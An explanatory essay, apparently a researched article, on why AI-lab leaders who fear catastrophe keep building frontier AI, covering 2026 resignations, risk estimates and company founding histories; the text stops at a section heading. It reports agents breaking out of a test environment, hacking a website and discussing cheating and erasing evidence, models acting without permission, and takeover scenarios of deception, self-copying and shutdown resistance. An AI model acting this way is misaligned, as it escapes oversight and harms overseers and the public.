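# Why people who fear advanced AI build it

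## People who fear advanced AI and build it

Many people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could kill or disempower humanity. Some of them run the companies that make it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and others work there as researchers. The best known of their several reasons for continuing is that somebody more dangerous would otherwise build it first. Many physicists helped build the atomic bomb for the same reason, because they feared that Germany would build one first.

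The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes and race anyway because "they believe no one else will act responsibly" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

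Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied within a day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The source for that remark is paddo's personal blog, but it fits Amodei's other statements. He had just published a proposal to slow AI development, and he said "We need to slow down" in a CBS News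 interview the same day, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

Coxon's account is better evidence of what his colleagues believe than of any misconduct. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead. He feared that a race would lead to corner-cutting later. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. His colleagues' replies are stronger evidence, because they still worked at Anthropic and had little to gain from agreeing. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation, which was of a familiar kind.

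### What they are building and what they fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier company is one that builds them. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so.

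Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the day after Coxon resigned. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he explained why alignment is hard with current methods. Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agent tries things, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. But the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. An agent may come to pursue the reward itself, or something that usually accompanies it, and then it has a motive to escape human control, gather resources and hide what it has done.

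Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this is no longer just theoretical. In the best known, OpenAI's agents worked together to break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, including some about how to cheat on their tasks and erase the evidence. Anthropic announced a breakout by its own models at about the same time, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither episode came close to a catastrophe, but both show the kind of behavior Christiano describes, in systems much weaker than the ones he worries about.

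These people worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors. Part of this has already happened. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI also did all of the research, each better algorithm would yield more and better automated researchers, which would find the next one sooner. Christiano thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, in which case six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He calls the evidence very uncertain, and thinks full automation of AI research could be several months or several years away. A fast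 loop would make misalignment worse because the technical problem gets harder as the systems get stronger, and because people have less time to notice a fault before it matters.

Catastrophe here means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or deaths on a comparable scale. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* sorted the feared routes to it roughly into misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people do harm more easily with AI's help, for example by designing a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. In loss of control, a sufficiently autonomous system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown, even if no human intends harm. Amodei warned in September that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

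The difference between misuse and loss of control affects whether it helps for careful people to build AI. A careful company can guard against misuse by refusing dangerous requests and restricting who gets its models. Its good intentions help prevent loss of control only as far as it knows how to align what it builds, and Hubinger's point was that Anthropic does not yet know how to align superintelligence.

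### Stated probabilities

Insiders call a person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe "p(doom)". The table gives figures from people who build AI or help lead AI companies. Christiano wrote down his September estimates himself. His November estimates come from a lecture in Toronto and a podcast interview. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on the lecture, and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the interview.

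| Person | Date | Event | Time span | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Not given | AI catastrophe, not further defined | None given | Up to 20% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | Christiano |
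| Paul Christiano | 10 November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build as fast as they can | None given | "Coin flip" | Wilkins |
| Paul Christiano | 10 November 2026 | Misalignment ends a person's normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | Maybe 20% | Wilkins |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Constantin |

These figures can't be used to rank how frightened these people are, because they are for different events. Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone. Amodei's could include outcomes that most people survive. Christiano's September figures are for loss of control, after which, he wrote, "most people could die", so extinction is only one possible result.

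The estimates also cover different time spans, and converting between them requires an assumption that nobody has supplied. If the yearly rate were constant, Christiano's 15% over three years would grow to about 42% over ten years, roughly four times Hubinger's 10%. But Christiano never said the rate is constant, and his own two figures imply that it rises after the first year. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, "over" 10%.

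Some of the figures also depend on conditions. Christiano's coin-flip estimate was for a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can. Wilkins opened with it as perhaps the best odds on offer "over the next year or so", but the quotation from the lecture gives no time frame and applies only to the fastest path. In the podcast, Christiano gave about 10% for the coming year and "significantly more than" that if developers race ahead without precautions. His one-year figure had been 4% in September. Constantin reported that one reason for the increase was a run of hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. Estimates from 2025, such as Amodei's, may therefore be out of date.

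None of the numbers is a measurement. Christiano said his was a way to convey how big he thinks the problem is, and that he had no model that would give precise or stable estimates. So I would not read much into the difference between 10% and 20%, but the order of magnitude matters. As Axios put it, almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

Surveys ask many researchers the same question, which removes some of these problems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15%. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was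 5%. Another group answered a version that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the median was 10%. This is odd because a catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap suggests that wording alone can change such answers by a factor of two. Worried researchers may also have been more or less likely than others to respond, which matters because the response rate was low. The survey is also three years old, so it provides little evidence of what researchers think after the events of 2026.

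### The apparent inconsistency

The puzzle is that some people work to bring about something they believe is likely to cause a catastrophe. Thompson observed that AI's leaders are begging the world to make them brake while pressing the accelerator in their work. "Likely" here means roughly a one in ten chance, which is less than even but enormous for an outcome of this size. These people fear superintelligence built before anyone knows how to align it, not AI in general. A researcher who makes this year's model a bit more capable is not building that superintelligence, but is bringing it closer.

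A person can consistently fear advanced AI and build it, because the choice to build depends on how much difference one person or company makes to the danger. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe if a company builds, and *q* is the probability if it stays out, then a founder who puts *p* at, for illustration, 10% and *q* at 12% has a reason to build, however terrible 10% is. If the founder instead puts *q* at 8%, building needs some other reason. The figures in the table all describe a world in which the companies are building, and none of them is an estimate of *q*. Hubinger's 10% therefore cannot settle whether Anthropic should exist, and neither could 1% or 50%.

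A person can resolve the inconsistency in several ways:

- The counterfactual argument holds that building is right because, without this builder, someone more dangerous would build the same thing.
- Others hope for influence from inside, as Christiano did when he joined OpenAI's board in the belief that the company could significantly reduce the risk.
- Some fear a rival state, above all China, and think that a halt at home would hand it the lead.
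- The benefits may be large enough to justify the risk, and Amodei has said, as Fortune (2025) reported, that "we can have such a good world if we get everything right".
- Private gain, in money, standing or the pleasure of the work, may keep people building whatever they believe.
- A person may not fully believe it, and may state a figure of 10% sincerely without ever acting as if it were true.

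Most people who build AI could probably give more than one of these reasons. Private gain and half-belief explain the conduct without justifying it, and either can also influence someone who sincerely gives one of the other reasons. Critics who call the warnings marketing reject the puzzle because they think the fear is not real.

### Three groups of builders

Coxon wrote about "the people building AI", and so did much of the coverage. That group includes people with very different jobs, and why they would build something they fear is harder to explain for some of them than for others.

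Founders and executives, such as Amodei at Anthropic and Sam Altman at OpenAI, decide whether a company exists, how fast it moves and what it releases. They have the most power over the difference between *p* and *q*, and usually the most money at stake. Axios reported that when Coxon resigned, Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. If the counterfactual argument fails, its failure matters most in the case of founders and executives.

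Until September, Coxon was a capabilities researcher, working to make AI models stronger. If one such researcher quits, little changes, because the company can hire another. Each researcher can therefore easily believe that "someone else would do it", although this reasoning is quite misleading when applied to the whole group. Constantin reported Christiano's view that a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

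Safety researchers at the same companies, like Hubinger and Marks, try to reduce the danger. The charge of inconsistency applies to them only indirectly, to the extent that their work helps the company develop AI faster or makes that development look more acceptable. People still mistake their views for the company's. Stanciuc called Hubinger "a serving executive", but Hubinger leads a research team, and his 10% was a personal estimate, not a commitment by Anthropic.

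The groups overlap. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, helps direct the research that makes its models more capable. In July he, Amodei and more than a thousand others signed an open letter, which Thompson quoted as warning of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun human control. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and took a job there making its models more capable.

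## How the frontier companies came to be founded

Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic resembled the way several frontier companies began. People who distrusted an existing AI developer left it, or failed to get control of it, and started building their own models. Sebastian Mallaby, author of the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that every early AI lab began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity".

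The evidence is much better for OpenAI than for the other companies. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public dozens of private emails and messages, whose writers did not know how the company would turn out or that strangers would read them. The evidence for Anthropic is mostly interviews from years later, when the founders already had a reputation to protect.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. The next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. According to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME, their mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, and to use it to solve humanity's problems.

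Legg already thought AGI could be very dangerous. In a 2011 interview, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely human extinction would be if people built AI badly, he put the chance within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought too few people knew about the risk, but he also worried that once they did, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

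Legg said in the same interview that nobody could make AGI safe without understanding how it would work, and that purely abstract analysis would be "very shaky". This is a reason to study AGI closely, but it doesn't show that he had to build one. He gave the interview a year after the founding, so it is only indirect evidence of why he helped start the company.

Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first large investor, had close to the opposite fear. He said in 2009 that he worried most that the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence takes off, would take too long to come. According to the article *DeepMind and Google*, he invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind first raised.

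Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best scientists into one team. If only one group was close to AGI, it could take its time. The idea occasionally came up in conversation as a mixture of a science-fiction space station and the Manhattan Project, according to passages quoted in a *Book review* of Mallaby's history. But such a team needed enormous amounts of money and computing power, and by 2013 Hassabis was tired of raising funds.

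Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million. Facebook had offered more, and Musk had also tried to buy the company. The reviewer concluded that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, but the terms also covered safety. In remarks published by the Oxford Martin School, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said that DeepMind took a lower offer partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board, though he had not been privy to the negotiations. Hassabis also obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. As early as October 2014, a video shown by the BBC mentioned the new ethics board and said Google had agreed not to give DeepMind's software to the US military, according to the transcript *Newsnight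 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)*.

The founders kept saying that safety mattered. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that everyone should think "very seriously" about it. They added in the next sentence that the potential benefits of AI would be vast.

The terms of the sale did not last. Google now sells services that include DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries, as TIME reported. In early 2025 it removed the ban on military use from its AI principles. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said Google's values had not changed and that the benefits "have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm". *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary that called the history of the sale a cautionary tale, reported that in 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for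 nearly anything, including autonomous weapons. DeepMind's founders had relied on promises from a much larger company, and after the sale they had little power to enforce them.

### OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange is in the Tech Emails archive of exhibits from the lawsuit.

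This is a brief version of the counterfactual argument that leaves out most of the reasoning. Altman gave no reason why Google would be more dangerous than a new organization, and didn't consider whether a new rival would make Google hurry. Even if AI development can't be stopped, it might still be possible to slow it. But this was a quick email to a friend, and the two men may have discussed all of this by phone.

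Altman's fuller plan, sent on 24 June, was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including himself and Musk, would decide how to use it for the good of the world. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of it. In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

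By then Musk had fallen out with Hassabis, turning against him after DeepMind rejected his bid, according to a review of Mallaby's book. Musk had also clashed with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX and heard its plans. When Musk helped launch OpenAI that December, with Hoffman among its backers, Hassabis felt double-crossed.

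In February 2016 Musk wrote to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This email and Altman's first one were mainly about who would control a system that worked. In neither did Musk or Altman say that Google would build a misaligned system. So OpenAI's first remedy was to spread AI widely. Brockman told *Wired* that if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check".

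The founders knew within weeks that this remedy had a weakness. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded much of the point. If AI improves very suddenly at some stage, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever proposed becoming less open as AGI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK" not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied "Yup".

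Recruitment comes up often in these emails. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Later that day he told Musk that everyone felt great, and that people were saying DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The founders may have believed every word of the announcement, but they also knew that a noble purpose would help them hire people Google could pay more.

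### Fear of one another

By 2017 AGI looked very expensive to OpenAI's founders. Sutskever wrote in July that OpenAI needed more than eight times as many graphics processors as it had, as soon as possible. He thought that with enough funding it had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". For the founders, fearing AGI included wanting to be the people who decided how it went. Musk and his colleagues concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and they began to negotiate over who would control a for-profit company.

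Musk insisted on between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to Brockman's messages at the time. In an email of 13 September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He pictured a board that might grow to sixteen members. He would appoint four of them, which would give him 25% of the influence, his minimum.

Sutskever and Brockman doubted this would happen. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They shared his worry that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

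In the same email, the two men told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions, and so had not pressed the question of control. People rarely admit such things in public, so private emails are useful evidence of motive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

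In January 2018 Elon Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who worked for Musk at Tesla, thought OpenAI might even be making things worse, because Google could easily copy whatever it published and apply it at a larger scale. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk agreed that this was the only path with any hope. Greg Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI and keep it a nonprofit if possible, and he warned that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." A few months later OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to stop competing in certain circumstances.

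Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he told the others that their chance of being relevant without dramatic change was "0%. Not 1%" and that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited profit.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The case ended before jurors could weigh whether the co-founders had misused Musk's donations and broken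 promises to him in order to enrich themselves (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*), so the verdict is not evidence of whether the founders were sincere.

Each side used the trial to attack the other's motives. OpenAI's lawyers said the lawsuit was a tactic to slow a competitor, since Musk had his own AI company by then. Musk denied it, though the timing of his filings did little to help him, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Both sides had a great deal to gain from their versions of events. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion.

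The same caution applies to accounts that the parties wrote during the litigation. OpenAI published a selection of the emails and commented that a nonprofit had seemed right in 2015, but that the founders "later came to realize" they needed another structure to attract capital. The emails partly support this. Musk suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit as early as November 2015, and in 2017 he wanted control of a for-profit. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish, just as the lawyers chose which exhibits to show. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* treated the 2017 power struggle as central to the dispute. The emails from that time are better evidence about the struggle than anything the founders said about it nine years later.

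In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, its members discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He said he had been very unhappy about the idea. The merger, which never happened, would have reunited two companies that had split over who should lead the work.

### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

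Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020, and in early 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. Announcing his departure, OpenAI said only that the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Anthropic announced its first large funding round that May and spoke of making AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret and steer. Tallinn, the investor who had witnessed Google's promises to DeepMind, led the round.

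The founders explained themselves more fully later. In 2023 Amodei said that his group at OpenAI had believed that models would keep getting better with more computing power, and that computing power alone was not enough because the models also needed alignment. The following year he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not why he left, and that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision when you could carry out your own. By 2025 he was stressing trust, and said that the leaders of an AI company must have sincere motives. These accounts are compatible, but the emphasis moves from technical beliefs toward other people's character, and no emails from 2020 are available to show which mattered more at the time. The founders' belief about computing power was an expectation that scaling would work rather than a fear, and they wanted to do the scaling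 themselves.

Musk incorporated his next company, xAI, on 9 March 2023, according to a Nevada filing. About two weeks later, an open letter he had signed came out, asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had therefore already started the company when the letter was published, contrary to the usual account that he called for a pause and then changed his mind. When he launched xAI in July, he told an audience that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well.

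Musk's fear had changed too. In April 2023 he complained that OpenAI was training its AI to lie, and he proposed a "maximum truth-seeking" AI instead. He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. This is a weak safety plan, because a machine might find people interesting and still treat them badly, as people do with animals they study. xAI later merged with SpaceX, and the reviewer of Mallaby's book found it strange to read Musk's old warnings about a big corporation controlling AI now that his own AI company belongs to a trillion-dollar one.

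Sutskever, who had been on the board that fired Altman, left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said the company would have a single product, a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not distort the work. They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Their announcement did not name a dangerous rival.

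| Company | Feared party | Feared outcome | Remedy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Nobody in particular; later, competing teams and military users | Extinction through badly built AI; an arms race | One leading team; an ethics board and a military ban as terms of sale | Legg's 2011 interview; news from 2014; later accounts |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google, and Hassabis in particular | One company or person controls AGI | A nonprofit rival that spreads AI widely | Emails from 2015 to 2018 |
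| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI's leadership, mostly by implication | Ever stronger models without enough safety work | A new company of trusted colleagues | Mostly interviews from 2023 on |
| xAI, 2023 | OpenAI and Google | AI that its makers train to mislead | A "truth-seeking" AI | Musk's public statements in 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Nobody named | Commercial pressure distorts safety work | No products before superintelligence | The founding announcement |

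### More companies in the race

Critics say that each company founded to make the race safer added another competitor. In purely numerical terms, this is plainly true of the four companies founded after DeepMind. Hassabis had hoped for a single careful project, and Mallaby writes that people who shared this hope saw the founding of OpenAI as "the Fall". From 2015 on, the founders usually distrusted a developer whose own founders were also worried about AI. Musk feared Hassabis, whose co-founder had called AI the century's greatest risk. Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk. Amodei's group left OpenAI, whose founders had promised to put safety first.

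It is harder to show that these people caused the race, because counting companies doesn't show what would have happened without them. Google had a second AI laboratory of its own, and Facebook was also hiring AI researchers at great expense. Without Anthropic, its founders would presumably have kept building models somewhere if they had stayed in the field.

The release of ChatGPT is better evidence. In 2022, according to Mallaby, AI companies were still fairly cautious about releasing new models. Anthropic had built a similar chatbot but had not released it. OpenAI heard a false rumor that Anthropic was about to do so, and rushed to release ChatGPT. Once consumers had embraced it, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". This account comes from one book, but if it is right, Anthropic sped up the race by having a chatbot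 it could release, even though it was holding it back.

The founders' replies differ. OpenAI's founders intended to add a competitor. If the greatest danger is one company controlling AGI, a second company reduces that danger, so critics have to argue that a hurried race is more dangerous than a monopoly. Sutskever's email about unscrupulous builders suggests that even he thought the world could safely have only a limited number of capable developers.

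Anthropic mainly argues that safety research needs frontier models and that a careful company can pull its competitors toward better practices. Musk says a pause was unrealistic, so he could only join or watch. His argument would be more convincing if he had waited to see what came of the letter before incorporating xAI. Safe Superintelligence can say that it doesn't compete for customers, but it has promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible, which still commits it to a race.

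Hassabis says he did not want a race, but his sale of DeepMind to Google gave the others much of their reason to start one, because it joined the leading AI team to one of the richest companies in the world. The safety board did not reassure Musk, even after he attended one of its meetings.

Mallaby leans toward thinking the race was inevitable. The reviewer disagrees, and suspects that people cite China to justify a competition they wanted for less noble reasons. The emails partly support the reviewer. In those made public, China comes up as a reason for changing course only in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's AI plans and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". OpenAI was a year and a half old by then, and its founders had organized to beat DeepMind, which was based in London.

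## The argument that someone worse would build it

OpenAI's founders thought it better to build AGI themselves than to leave it to DeepMind, but they hardly explained why in their emails. People at the frontier companies still reason in much the same way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Samuel Marks gave commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as two reasons why companies keep building what they fear.

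Written out in full, the counterfactual argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not this builder does.
2. The builder who would probably get there instead is more dangerous.
3. This builder's taking part lowers the total risk of catastrophe.
4. Lowering the total risk makes taking part permissible.

People often state only the first two and treat the rest as obvious. But even if someone worse is certain to build superintelligence, a careful newcomer doesn't necessarily help, because it may compete with the worse builder instead of replacing it. A person can also agree that taking part lowers the risk and still think it wrong, just as someone might refuse to join a robbery even to stop the robbers from shooting anyone.

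### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a long explanation of why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, for Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years studying how dangerous advanced AI might be. He was going to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave.

Carlsmith is more pessimistic than many people who use the counterfactual argument. He puts the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows is to get lucky and find that alignment doesn't need major scientific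 advances, or else to use weaker AI systems to make those advances very quickly. People would struggle to check the systems' work and wouldn't know whether the systems were undermining it.

Carlsmith doesn't think that medical and economic benefits justify such a risk. He argues that even a selfish person who cared only about the near future would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learned more about safety. He therefore thinks the only viable kind of justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it instead.

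He warns that the argument has bad versions, such as that of someone who expects others to build it and simply wants "to be part of the action". Elon Musk came close to this version in June 2025. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI and robotics, then realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and preferred being a participant to being a spectator. He also said the result would most likely be good, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Both remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Musk assumed that somebody would build the technology, but he didn't claim that his taking part would make it safer.

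### Will somebody build it anyway?

The case for inevitability starts with access to hardware and algorithms. Graphics processors are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so several companies will soon be able to do what only one can do today. Yudkowsky, who opposes building superintelligence, once estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he wrote, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

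The philosopher Nick Bostrom has stated a more general version, the "technological completion conjecture". According to this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. The conjecture doesn't include a date, so it could be true even if superintelligence were delayed by fifty years, which might be long enough to learn how to build it safely.

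Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky and argues against giving up. She suspects that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Societies have held back many valuable technologies, including human cloning, out of concern for safety or ethics. Even where nobody objects, small obstacles can greatly slow a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

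A delay of a year or two could help a lot. Safety researchers would have more time, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus was spreading. A short delay might also lead to a longer one if new evidence persuaded more people in the meantime.

Grace also thinks that coordination can be simpler than people imagine. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it would do them no good. If superintelligence would probably kill whoever built it, spreading that knowledge could remove much of the temptation to build it. The comparison is weaker at the probabilities that builders state. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and expects enormous gains otherwise may want to take the gamble, whereas eating sand has no upside. Grace recognizes that some people would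 remain irrational or have unusual values, but she lists many other ways to slow AI down that don't require all the world's governments to agree. Funders can move money to less dangerous research, chip makers can choose their customers, and researchers can decline to do the work.

Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also make it so. Suppose five companies each expect the other four to build it whatever happens. Each concludes that stopping would achieve nothing, so each continues, and each takes the others' work as proof that it was right. The prediction is accurate, but only because all five believed it. The same thing can happen among employees. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". A researcher who does so gives the others more evidence that it is.

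The word "we" makes the mistake easier to make. Grace complains that people say "we" can't slow down because others won't, without saying who "we" are. An engineer in California may be unable to change what a rival company does, but that company's employees can, and the engineer may know some of them.

Defenders can reply that a belief that makes itself true is still true. If four companies would continue, the fifth can't stop them by closing. This is a fair answer to the demand that one company quit alone, but that company can still announce that it would stop if the others did. It loses little if they refuse, and if they were continuing only because they expected it to continue, the announcement gives them less reason to.

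The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace", and Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, thought that a consensus was forming among the industry's leaders. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But OpenAI also said that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released. These companies can evidently stop some of their work for a while when something alarms them, but nobody has yet seen them stop for long while a competitor continued.

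If one careful company left, somebody else would therefore quite likely still build superintelligence eventually. The counterfactual argument also assumes that nobody could delay it for long enough to matter, which is much less certain. If a delay gave researchers time to solve alignment, even a careless builder might then be fairly safe.

### Is the other builder more dangerous?

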